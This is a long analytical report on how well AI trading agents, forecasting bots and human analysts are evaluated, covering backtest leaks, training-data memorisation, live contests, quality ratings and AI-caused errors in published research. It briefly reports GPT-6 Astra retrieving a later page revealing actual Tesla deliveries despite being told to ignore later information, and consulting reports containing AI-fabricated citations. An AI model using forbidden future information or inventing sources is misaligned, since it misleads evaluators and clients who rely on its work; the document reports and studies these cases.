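Failing the test is weak evidence that any single run lacked skill. One run's alpha has a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, so an agent that really beat its benchmark by 10 points a year would usually have failed too. The average alpha over all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to 0.1%. That range should probably be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats the six models' results in the same period as independent even though they all traded in the same market.

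Wang also used a program to replace the company in each of the 9,101 individual trades with a random one from the same sector on the same day and compare the results. Without skill, a run's trades would rank at the 50th percentile of these substitutes on average, and the agents' trades ranked at the 54th.

Over the 20 trading days after a purchase, the shares that the agents bought beat the market by 1.01% on average, with a t-statistic of 2.8. The shares they sold went on to beat it by 0.94%, so an evaluator who checked only the purchases could easily have got a better impression of the agents. Both groups did well because Wang's list contains companies that are large today, many of which are large because their shares rose in the years tested. The same flaw explains how a portfolio split equally among all 56 shares could gain 40% in 2020.

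Chance in a model's replies adds to luck in the market. Wang ran some models several times with different random seeds. In the blind runs, the seed determines each company's code name, which should make no difference to a good analyst. Yet two runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. By comparison, the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

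Even that ranking is unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first in the 2026 blind runs with a return of 8.1%, but it had only one such run. GPT-5.6 Luna had six, with returns from 1.5% to 16.1%, so a single run of each model could have placed it first or fifth.

### Headlines from after the close

A fair backtest gives the agent only information that was available at the time. Wang used a trading rule that needs no AI to show how easily a backtest can fail to do this. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat expectations or raised its outlook, and bets against the share after a headline reports that the company missed expectations or cut its outlook.

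When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) a trade. When Wang used each headline's actual publication time and priced the trade at the next market open, the rule lost 6.7 basis points (0.067%) a trade. If someone could put all their money into one such trade every day for a year, they would more than double it at the first rate and lose about 16% at the second.

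The difference comes from the market's closing time. US trading normally ends at 16:00 in New York, and companies often announce results afterwards. A headline from 16:05 has the same date as the 16:00 closing price, so the faulty backtest buys at a price from before the news. Trades on the 178 headlines from after the close earned 103 basis points each in that backtest, more than the rule's entire profit.

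This mistake didn't help the language models when Wang introduced it into their runs. Their orders still went through at the next opening price, which already reflected the evening's news. A backtest that let them trade at the earlier closing price could have credited them with some of the overnight price change.

Wang's program searches for leaks like this one by replaying the model's recorded answers in a market where every price and headline after a chosen day is random. Everything shown to the agent up to that day should stay the same, and any change means that later information has leaked in. Wang tested the program by planting 48 leaks. It caught all of them when the chosen days were days on which the agent made decisions, but with fixed calendar dates it missed three of the four kinds of leak in the 2026 runs.

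Running this check doesn't require domain expertise. But a reader who has only a description of a backtest won't see why "we matched news to prices by date" is a warning sign without knowing that companies often report results after the market closes.

### Models that remember the answers

Giving a model only the news available at the time doesn't make a backtest fair if the model learned what happened next during its training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

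Despite this memory, GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions for 2022 were no more accurate with real company names than with code names. Across all the models, runs with real names earned 1.3 points more on average, but mainly because the agents held more shares.

Memory seems to have mattered more in other tests. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, a model reading transcripts of 2019 earnings calls named COVID-19 as a risk, and telling it to ignore later knowledge didn't help. In another, *Profit Mirage*, the Sharpe ratios of AI trading agents fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved past the end of the models' training data.

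Markets also change between periods, so memory may not explain all of that fall. A cleaner comparison tests ordinary models over the same dates as models trained only on earlier text. Researchers trained each ChronoGPT-Instruct model only on text from before a given year. A strategy based on these models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. The restricted models may also be weaker in other ways, so memory explains at most 38% to 46% of the ordinary models' results. That is a large bias, but more than half of the apparent skill in that task remains without it.

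The simplest protection is to test a model only on dates after its training data ends. This usually leaves less than a year or two of data from one kind of market, and data collection has to start over with each new model.

### What published backtests leave out

*FINSABER*, a testing system from *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), takes the opposite approach. It accepts the risk that models remember the test period in exchange for a longer record, covering two decades and more than 100 securities. In these broader tests, the advantages that earlier studies had reported for AI strategies mostly faded. The models had read about many of those years, which should have improved their results if it had any effect, so a disappointing result is more convincing than a good one would be.

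Most studies are much shorter. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Ten of them used real prices and gave enough dates to show how long their tests lasted, and in eight of those ten the longest test lasted less than a year. The paper also checked what the 18 studies reported about six threats to a backtest. None gave full information about the timing of its data, what the model might have memorized, how it chose the assets, its trading costs, or how it selected the version it tested. On the sixth threat, whether the results covered more than one kind of market, four studies did so according to the paper's text and six according to its table.

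Some of the problems are easy to overlook. *CryptoTrade* tested an agent on cryptocurrencies in 2023 but justified its choice of coins by their market values in June 2024. If the researchers chose the coins that way, the test left out any coin that collapsed in between. *FinMem*, one of the best-known trading agents, has adjustable risk settings, and its developers picked the setting with the highest return in the test period. They repeated their runs five times, which measures random variation in the model's replies but doesn't correct for choosing the setting after seeing the results.

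Costs can change the picture too. In an independent reproduction of another agent, *TradingAgents*, the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

Xu and colleagues chose the 18 studies by hand. They didn't rerun any of the systems, so they can't say how much these gaps inflated the returns. Their review is still good evidence that a reader usually can't tell from a published backtest whether an agent has skill. Someone with finance training would at least know which missing details to ask for.

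### Live tests

A live test avoids both kinds of look-ahead, because neither the news feed nor the model can contain what hasn't happened yet. But each trading day happens only once, so nobody can rerun the test with other random seeds or test models released later on the same days under live conditions.

Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, gave 21 models simulated money and live prices for 50 trading days in 2025. All 21 made money on a list of US shares, returning between 1.8% and 6.3%. They also bet on events through Polymarket, a prediction market, where 17 lost money and results ranged from −58% to +21%. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket. Across all the models, success in one market had almost no relation to success in the other. Luck would produce this pattern, but the two markets may also reward different abilities.

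Yu and colleagues argue that the models weren't guessing, because returns generally fell when the researchers delayed each decision by several days. On Polymarket, the delay reduced returns by up to about 2%. In shares, a two-day delay slightly improved returns, which suggests that fresh decisions added very little there. The Sharpe ratios for shares ran from 0.60 to 2.64, but after 50 days the 95% range around each is about 9 units wide. Comparisons between models that hold many of the same shares are less noisy, because chance price movements affect both, but they are still too noisy to make the ranking reliable. The test used live prices but, as Xu and colleagues point out, left out trading fees, so it wasn't fully realistic.

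*Agent Market Arena* tested five models in each of four agent designs, such as a single analyst or a simulated hedge fund with many roles. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) report its first two months of simulated trading in shares of Tesla and the drug company BioMarin, and in Bitcoin and Ethereum. They conclude that agents consistently beat buying and holding, and that the design matters more than the model.

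The paper's figures support neither conclusion very well. Holding Tesla returned 46.9%, while the best agent returned 40.8% with smaller swings. Only two of the 20 combinations beat holding Bitcoin. Changing the model in one design moved its return on Tesla from −38.7% to +21.9%, but the simulated hedge fund's results were identical to two decimal places with all five models in all four assets. The hedge fund's results are part of the evidence that the choice of model matters little. Either the five models traded identically for two months or something went wrong in the test.

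In autumn 2025, the research lab Nof1 ran *Alpha Arena*, a contest in which six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* cites memorisation of older tests as a reason for trading live. The contest lasted just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, and between $4,126 and $5,799 for the other four.

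An investor who isn't taking reckless risks almost never loses half their money in two weeks, so the contest is some evidence of how four of the models handled risk. Qwen3 Max's profit is weak evidence that it could trade well, because six accounts taking large risks will often include one that makes money. When the next season began in November, ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) named a leader after one day, when the results were even weaker evidence of skill.

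### Thousands of agents in the same market

The largest record of LLM trading agents comes from DX Research Group, a lab that runs them for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the lab's systems. In the first, 3,505 agents traded users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days and paid 2.3% on every swap, and 16% of the accounts ended with a profit. In the second, several hundred agents traded crypto futures between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders.

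The comparison with humans may be too harsh on the agents because the human sample came from a public leaderboard, and also too generous because the simulated accounts left out slippage and the cost of holding positions overnight. But the lab had reason to want good results, so its finding that neither group of agents could predict the direction of prices is easy to believe.

The thousands of agents were not independent tests, however. In the first system, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within a single hour. Barton and colleagues calculate that treating each position as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, which is like counting every observation six times. They have also withdrawn three of their earlier findings, including an apparent trading edge that came from wrong timestamps.

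Small differences in timing also mattered. The lab ran pairs of identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. One pair ended at −$88 and +$21, and another at +$9 and −$75. A customer comparing two agents over a similar period could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in quality.

### Contests that do separate forecasters

It is much easier to tell forecasters apart by outcomes when there are many separate questions and nobody has to beat a market price. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly gives AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters the same questions. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) compares the professionals' answers to 96 questions from the second quarter of 2025 with those of the ten best bots. The professionals won by a margin that would appear about once in 100,000 tries if the two teams were equally good.

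Fewer than 100 outcomes were enough to establish this difference. Some of the questions Metaculus uses are about companies. In spring 2026, for example, they included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file for a share offering before 15 March.

Rankings in open contests need more care because they can reflect how much an entrant took part. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, the bot that *AI forecasting in 2026* follows came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. It was also 33rd among the 54 who forecast on most of the questions. Everyone who beat it was in that group, so much of its high rank came from taking part more than most entrants did. In the autumn 2025 Cup, an earlier bot likewise came 23rd out of 539 and 23rd among the 42 most active entrants.

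AI systems have probably caught up with the best human forecasters since the 2025 comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports this for the institute's own test, which takes some of its questions from prediction markets. But matching the best human forecasters doesn't mean AI systems can beat a market. On the market questions, forecasters can see the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters in the test had done worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had convincingly beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters. The comparison with the price is more relevant to an investor, because a buy rating is useful only if it adds information that the price doesn't already reflect.

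Company earnings fall between these cases, because companies report them regularly and a forecaster doesn't have to beat a share price. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave GPT-4 company accounts without names or dates and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. They reported that GPT-4 was right more often than human analysts and concluded that it wasn't relying on memory.

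Later work has made that conclusion less secure. According to Ren and colleagues, *The Memorization Problem* found that models could work out hidden company names and dates from small clues. Xu and colleagues add that when a model fails to recall information in a test, a different question might still bring it out. This doesn't show that GPT-4 remembered the earnings, and the result may well be right. Asking a current model to forecast earnings that companies haven't yet reported could settle the matter for that model.

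### What outcomes catch, and how late

Tracking outcomes reveals reckless risk-taking sooner than other faults. The agents in DX Research Group's second system typically used five times leverage, which means they held positions worth five times the money behind them. They did so in both the calmest markets and the most volatile, where prices moved almost six times as much. In the lab's records for 8 June to 24 July 2026, 205 of their 6,400 completed positions ended in liquidation, a forced closure after heavy losses. These 3% of positions accounted for 74% of the gross losses. Anyone reading the accounts would have seen the problem within seven weeks, but a specialist could have objected on the first day, because standard practice is to borrow less when prices swing more.

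A lack of forecasting skill takes longer to detect, perhaps a few months if someone asks enough separate questions, and a lack of skill at picking shares takes longer still. Wang needed 91 runs over nearly three years of market data to reduce the margin of error on the average alpha to about 2.4 percentage points a year, and a customer who watches one agent for a year has far less data. Errors in a backtest can also stay hidden until the agent trades live and does worse than its owner expected, and the owner may blame bad luck.

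Some failures may never show up in the results. With the Calder note, the first bad year would appear only in accounts published in early 2030. If the water utility happened to extend its programme, readers could never tell from the note's record that its author had missed the risk.

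## Whether highly rated analysis turns out right

If highly rated analyses usually turned out right, an evaluator could trust a high rating without waiting for the results. Testing whether they do requires having readers rate each analysis and later comparing it with what happened, and few studies have done both.

### Two research firms and four AI agents

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) at JPMorgan Chase collected both for reports on 25 large US companies. They took 100 professional reports from two research firms they call A and B. These reports came out a few weeks before the companies' results for the first two quarters of the 2025 financial year. Four AI research agents then wrote reports on the same companies, following an outline based on each firm's reports.

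A report could score from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on each of four qualities: coverage, coherence, assumptions and depth of analysis. Grading one report took an expert tens of hours, so Haque and colleagues used an AI judge. To choose the judge, they had eight experts grade four reports on each of eight companies, with at least two experts per report. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 80% of pairs of reports, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4. But AI agents had written all these reports, so the test didn't measure how well GPT-5 judges professionals' work.

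The table compares Firm A with the agents that followed its outline. Forecast error is the average gap between forecast and actual figures, such as revenue and earnings, as a percentage of their midpoint.

| Report by | Quality | Forecast error | Right direction after 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 2.84 | 17.1% | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini | 2.31 | 23.1% | 72.7% | 61.9% |
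| Perplexity | 2.12 | 27.6% | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 21.5% | 63.3% | 76.9% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 17.5% | 51.4% | 61.8% |

Firm A ranked first for both quality and forecasts. But among the agents, the forecast ranking was almost the reverse of the quality ranking. Grok shared the lowest quality score and made the best forecasts, while Perplexity had the second-highest quality score and made the worst forecasts. The agents ranked differently again on citations, with sources supporting 86% of OpenAI's claims, 76% of Perplexity's, 70% of Gemini's and 53% of Grok's.

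Authors whose reports were rated higher tended to make more accurate share-price calls when judged after three months (rank correlation 0.67), but less accurate ones when the same reports were judged after six (−0.56). With five authors and at most 50 calls each, a swing like this is to be expected. In the paper's second set of results, which covers three of the agents, Gemini was right 76.5% of the time after six months and OpenAI 66.7%, the reverse of their order in the first set.

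The measure of direction is crude too, because it counts a buy rating as right if the price rose at all, even if the market rose more. A system that rates nearly everything a buy will therefore score well in a year when most prices rise. That may be why GPT-4o with an ordinary web search got the direction right 84.2% of the time, even though its reports scored only 1.50 for quality.

The two firms covered the same companies in the same quarters, which makes for a more revealing comparison:

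| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.84 | 1.96 |
| Error in revenue | 10.6% | 21.7% |
| Error in earnings per share | 27.6% | 3.7% |
| Error in target price after 6 months | 30.2% | 12.9% |
| Right direction after 6 months | 53.3% | 83.3% |

The firm with the much lower rating was more accurate on everything here except revenue. But Firm B made few calls (its percentages are consistent with 15 correct out of 18), and the firms may define earnings per share differently.

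Part of Firm A's higher rating seems to come from its format. The same four agents averaged 2.12 for quality when they followed Firm A's outline and 1.65 when they followed Firm B's. That difference of 0.47 is more than half the gap between the firms' own ratings. A fuller outline may lead an agent to do more analysis, so the higher scores may not be due to presentation alone.

The agents' accuracy figures may also be too high, because the agents wrote their reports after the professionals had published, and sometimes after the company had announced its results. Haque and colleagues told them to ignore later information and found that nearly all their citations were to earlier sources, but an agent can read a page without citing it. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra searched the web for pages from before 24 March 2026 and got one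 from July that gave Tesla's actual second-quarter deliveries.

Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by giving agents a frozen database, and tested newer models on 86 research assignments. GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 68.1 out of 100, although it was also the AI judge. It scored 78.9 on evidence-gathering tasks and 52.5 on forecasting and modelling. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, third overall, scored highest on the criteria that depended on later events. Kimi K3 earned higher simulated returns than Claude Opus 5.5 despite a lower research score. However, returns are a poor measure of forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that two agents with identical forecasts can earn different amounts if they bet different sums.

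### Ten months of Spanish shares

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) ran a live test from April 2025 to January 2026, described in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator (the CNMV). At the start of each month, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity scored the 35 stocks in Spain's main share index on how likely they were to beat the index. Each model's portfolio consisted of the five highest-scoring stocks and bets against the five lowest-scoring ones.

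The paper also examines the models' reasoning and lists 22 kinds of mistake. One model assessed the travel technology firm Amadeus IT using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire. Others treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, or gave every bank the same score, 0.85. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk warn of a "fluency trap", in which well-written explanations hide such mistakes. They chose not to report how often each mistake occurred, so readers can't check whether the models that made fewer mistakes earned more.

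The study does allow a comparison of three ways of asking the model. The first was a simple question. The second was a detailed prompt that told the model which measures to use and how to weight them. In the third, a person reviewed the answers to the detailed prompt and had the model correct its mistakes.

| Method | Average monthly lead over the index | Companies classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
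| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed prompt | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Detailed prompt with human review | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The paper concludes that models can beat the market under supervision and that human oversight remains essential. The returns fit that conclusion, but human review slightly lowered the share of companies that the models classified correctly (last column).

Most of the improvement in returns came from the detailed prompt, which contained a scoring formula, so the improvement may be weak evidence of how well the models reason. A fifth of each score, for example, came from how cheap the shares were relative to earnings and assets, and 9% from recent price gains. If cheap, rising shares did well in those ten months, a spreadsheet with the same formula would have done well too. Running one alongside the models would have shown how much the models added.

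Ten months is also a very short record. With ten observations, a simple t-statistic has to reach about 2.26, rather than the usual 2, to be significant at the 5% level. The t-statistics calculated from the paper's figures for human review are 2.8 for Gemini, 2.1 for Perplexity, 1.9 for ChatGPT and 1.8 for DeepSeek, so only Gemini's is significant. The paper reports stronger results for Perplexity, but it uses a correction that tends to overstate significance in very short records.

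The best test of whether better reasoning pays is the step from the detailed prompt to human review, which added 0.8 points a month. If the monthly gap between the two portfolios has a standard deviation of 3 points, which is a guess, an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size would take

(2.8 × 3 / 0.8)² = 110 months,

or about nine years. The reviews also sometimes continued after the first trading day of the month. Although the reviewers were supposed to use only earlier information, they could have seen how the shares had started to move.

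Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk urge caution because they have only ten observations, and say they weren't trying to produce definitive performance estimates. Their study is good evidence that models made mistakes a knowledgeable reader could catch, but weak evidence that catching them raised returns.

### Target prices and star analysts

Human analysts have much longer records. *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?* (Bradshaw, Brown and Huang, 2013) examined analysts' 12-month target prices from 2000 to 2009. Only 38% of targets had been met when the 12 months ended, and the average error was 45%. On average, the targets implied returns 15 percentage points too high. If the Calder note were typical, Calder's shares would rise about 10% from $16, rather than the 25% needed to reach $20.

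Prices reached 64% of targets at some point during the year. But a price that moves at random without a trend is about twice as likely to touch a target at some point as to be beyond it at the end. Chance can therefore explain why 64% is so much higher than 38%. Analysts can also raise their hit rates by setting modest targets. An analyst who always predicts a 1% rise will often be right but tell people little.

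Some analysts were consistently better than others at setting price targets, but the differences were too small to matter much economically. Investors apparently realized this, because share prices didn't react more strongly to new targets from analysts whose recent targets had been accurate.

The magazine Institutional Investor polls fund managers every year and publishes a list of star analysts, the All-America Research Team. Emery and Li (2009), in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?*, studied this list and a similar one in The Wall Street Journal for the years 1993 to 2005. Being well known helped analysts get onto either list more than performing well did. In the year after being listed, the magazine's stars were no better than other analysts at forecasting earnings or recommending shares, and the newspaper's stars made significantly worse recommendations.

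Fang and Yasuda (2013), in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, reached the opposite conclusion about the magazine's list. They built portfolios from the recommendations of all the stars and from those of other analysts, then compared the portfolios' alphas from 1994 to 2009. For investors who heard the recommendations early, the stars' recommendations were worth up to 0.6 percentage points a month more than other analysts'. For everyone else, only buy ratings from the highest-ranked stars were worth more, by about 0.3 points a month.

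Fang and Yasuda also tested whether this was skill:

- If the stars had just been lucky before the vote, their lead should have shrunk afterwards. It stayed almost the same.
- If investors were simply following famous names, the price gains should have reversed later. They didn't.
- If stars relied on private information from company managers, their lead should have shrunk after a US rule banned selective disclosure in 2000. It didn't shrink significantly.

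The two studies may disagree partly because they measured performance differently. Emery and Li divided an analyst's lead over the industry by its volatility. Fang and Yasuda object that this penalises an analyst whose recommendations earn more but vary more. The evidence from Europe is mixed. In *Rising and Senior Stars in European Financial Analyst Rankings*, Gresse and Porteu de la Morandiere (2016) found that analysts needed good recommendations to get onto the magazine's list but not to stay on it, and that the size of an analyst's employer mattered most for recognition.

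Even if Fang and Yasuda are right, the fund managers' votes are a weak guide for an ordinary reader, who sees a recommendation only after the biggest clients have had a chance to act on it.

The managers who vote are mainly looking for qualities other than accuracy. Fang and Yasuda note that accurate earnings forecasts and good stock picks usually rank near the bottom of the dozen or so qualities these managers say they want, while responsiveness ranks highly. IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014) reports that analysts at investment firms pay little attention to star status when deciding whose research to use. They value industry knowledge and frequent contact with company managers, and often use brokers' research to learn about an unfamiliar industry quickly.

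AI may be making this more pronounced. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reports that 70% of large asset managers expect AI to take over routine coverage of companies, and that research budgets are shifting towards access to senior analysts and distinctive ideas.

### Style, luck or the wrong outcome

Ratings may be only weakly related to results because readers reward style. The agents' higher scores with Firm A's outline suggest this. So does the finding that students preferred GPT-4's analyses to professionals' but predicted prices no better after reading them. Experts' written criteria can also reward wrong answers. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, a model's range for future revenue missed the actual figure but earned 15.8 points because it was narrow. The experts rewrote the rule when they noticed.

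Alternatively, good reasoning may improve forecasts, with chance hiding most of the benefit. Firm A's results partly fit this explanation. Its reports scored highest, and it clearly beat all four agents at forecasting revenue, operating profit and net income, which depend mostly on the business. It lost its advantage when predicting the direction of share prices, which are much noisier.

Forecasting tournaments offer some support too. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) had language models score forecasters' written explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning. The combined score correlated only 0.19 with accuracy on individual forecasts, so it explained less than 4% of the variation. But over 90% of the statistically significant links between individual patterns and accuracy were in the direction the researchers expected. Better reasoning seems to help a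 little on each question, which could add up over many questions.

Signs of quality in human analysts' research may not work for AI. Pope and Wang found that the number of different kinds of forecast an analyst makes about a company is a usable guide to the quality of the research, perhaps because each extra forecast takes work. A language model can add ten more in seconds, so their number would be a poor guide to the quality of its analysis.

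Readers may also be right to value new information, which accuracy doesn't measure. BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts' earnings forecasts* reports that analysts who rely less on companies' own guidance make less accurate forecasts, but their forecasts contain more that the market doesn't already know, and they are more likely to become stars. Someone who copies Calder's guidance could have an excellent accuracy record and still be of no use to an investor who has already read that guidance.

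### How to tell the explanations apart

If luck is hiding a real link, the link should become stronger as each author accumulates results. Suppose that 5% of the variation in single results comes from lasting differences between authors and the rest is luck. With n independent results per author, the share that isn't luck rises to

n × 0.05 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.05)

and the correlation a researcher would observe is the true one multiplied by the square root of this share. The table compares a world in which ratings track an author's long-run accuracy well (a true correlation of 0.6) with one in which they mostly track style (0.1):

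| Results per author | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.6 | If the true one is 0.1 | Authors needed to detect the 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 430 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 24 |

With one result per author, the two cases look almost the same, but a study of 40 authors with 20 results each could usually distinguish them. Haque and colleagues' comparison had five authors, so it couldn't have distinguished them even with perfect ratings.

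AI systems make such a study easier, because 40 of them could forecast 20 companies' next earnings on the same day. Graders would have to finish before the companies reported, because knowing that profits collapsed may make the reasoning seem weaker. Grading would be most of the work. If each system wrote one report and two experts each spent 20 hours on every report, grading would take 1,600 hours, or most of a working year for one person. The systems would also need to differ in more than their prompts.

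Researchers could also test whether readers give higher ratings to useful new information by measuring how much accuracy each forecast adds when combined with company guidance or the average analyst's forecast. If highly rated authors' forecasts add more but are no more accurate on their own, readers are rewarding new information.

Researchers could test the effect of style without waiting to see whether the analysis turns out right. They could prepare four versions of the Calder note. Two would mention the end of the water utility's programme and two would leave it out, and each pair would have one version in polished prose and one in plain prose. Each expert would grade only one version. If polish raised grades more than the omission lowered them, that would be direct evidence that the experts were rewarding style.

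## Errors found in use, and who found them

The evidence about who finds flaws in ordinary use comes from published cases and surveys. An experimenter can plant a flaw in the Calder note and count how many readers find it, but outside an experiment nobody knows in advance whether a note contains one.

### A book that its supposed author never wrote

One of the best-documented cases comes from consulting rather than investment analysis. Deloitte wrote a 237-page report for an Australian government department, which paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for it and put it online in July 2025. The report was about the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, for example by pausing their payments (RealKM, 2025). Some of its academic sources didn't exist, and it contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

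Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, flagged errors in the Deloitte report less than a month later. According to Newser's *Australia Paid Deloitte $290K for a Report. There's an AI Issue*, the first error he noticed was a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. According to Accounting Times, the report attributed over a dozen invented points to Rudge's colleagues.

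Anyone can check whether a book exists by searching a library catalogue. Rudge's knowledge of the field mattered because it gave him a reason to doubt that this one existed. A clerk or a program that routinely looked up every reference would probably have found the same error before publication, even without a reason to doubt the book.

Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte posted a corrected version in early October, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations. If so, the findings never depended on the missing sources. Rudge's discovery is good evidence that nobody had checked the references properly, but it doesn't show whether the recommendations were sound.

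Outsiders found errors in other consulting firms' work by looking for them. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined a KPMG report on AI agents published in October 2025. Only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings, including that the report made false claims about how the bank UBS and London's transport authority use AI. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026. Any UBS staff who read it could have immediately recognized the claim about their own bank as false.

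OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) records that GPTZero also found invented citations in four reports PwC Middle East had published since 2024. GPTZero chooses which reports to examine and gets publicity from such discoveries, so its cases aren't evidence of how common the problem is.

Spotting some errors requires a sense of what a number should be. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, argues that an analytical review would have exposed a US$200 billion error by EY Canada. In such a review, someone asks whether a figure is plausible given what else they know.

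### Old policy with a new date

The clearest finance case of 2026 is a weekly property note that the Chinese broker Founder Securities published on 9 June. It reported that China's cabinet, the State Council, had met two days earlier and called for new measures to reduce the stock of unsold homes. Reporters checked the government's website and found that the passage described a meeting on 7 June 2024. The cabinet had met on 5 June 2026, but not about property. The reporters, whose account was carried by East Money (东方财富网), also wrote that the note had disappeared from two major data services by 17 June.

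It isn't clear who noticed the error first, or whether AI caused it. People in the industry told reporters that a complete, accurate passage with the wrong date is typical of a language model. Founder hadn't responded when the account appeared. A hurried analyst could have made the same mistake by copying one of several social media posts that had already given the old passage a 2026 date.

Lack of domain expertise probably doesn't explain the error. Two property analysts signed the note, and Sina Finance argues that people who follow housing policy for a living couldn't have been so wrong about such an important meeting. They probably had the knowledge to catch the error but didn't apply it. Sina Finance points out that weekly notes follow a template and that plausible policy statements are especially likely to get through review. Experiments on deference suggest that a reviewer may instead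 have had doubts but trusted the draft.

Searching the web to confirm the date might have made things worse, because a reviewer would have found the misdated posts, which may have copied one another. The reviewer could establish the date only from the government's own record.

Tracking outcomes would probably not have revealed this error. If property shares had risen in the following weeks, the note would have looked good.

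The Securities Association of China found cases beyond Founder's note. Its report on brokers' research in 2025, which East Money covered in October 2026, found that some analysts had used incorrect AI-generated material in public without checking it, and that brokers generally hadn't defined what analysts may use AI for. Li Jianfeng blames poor records as much as poor checking, because drafts mix public information, interview notes, commercial data and AI output, and by the time a reviewer sees a draft, nobody can tell where each sentence came from.

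### Surveys by companies that sell software

Published cases can't show how often errors get through, so several companies have surveyed the people who do the work. Macabacus, which sells software for building and checking financial models, surveyed its own users for a report in September 2026. Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, surveyed executives, and Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* describes the results. City AM's *Businesses are suffering financial losses from faulty AI advice* covers a survey by Dext, a bookkeeping software company. All three companies benefit if readers worry about AI errors.

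| Survey | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Macabacus | Its users in finance | 62% believe an AI error reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year |
| Workiva | Finance, audit and sustainability executives | 26% say internal audits found AI errors that had reached the board or outsiders |
| Dext | UK accountants and bookkeepers | 31% see client mistakes caused by bad AI advice every week |

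The Macabacus figure includes errors that reached a manager inside the firm but never got to a client. The press release, Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error* (2026), describes the sample as the company's 75,000 users, but that is the number of people who use the software, not the number who replied.

Many of the 62% were also guessing, since they chose an answer along the lines of "probably, but no one noticed". The press release appears to say that 46% of all respondents gave this answer, which would leave 16% who know of an error. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reads the figure as 46% of the 62%, which would leave about a third of all respondents.

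Even taken at face value, 62% needn't mean that review works badly. Suppose someone sends out one AI-assisted document a week for 50 weeks, and review lets a flawed one through 2% of the time. The chance of at least one error in the year is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

although 98% of the documents were fine. Most respondents' firms use AI daily or weekly, so a high figure is what one would expect from a fairly low error rate. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the errors were, and the survey can't show this.

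Macabacus also found that 43% of junior staff (analysts and associates) said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of senior staff (vice presidents and above). Randall worries that errors pass through more easily when the people who produce the work are more confident than those who review it. But a sceptical reviewer seems better placed to catch mistakes than a confident one. Confident reviewers would be more worrying, and 84% of the executives Workiva surveyed were at least somewhat confident in AI output for an annual report even without human review.

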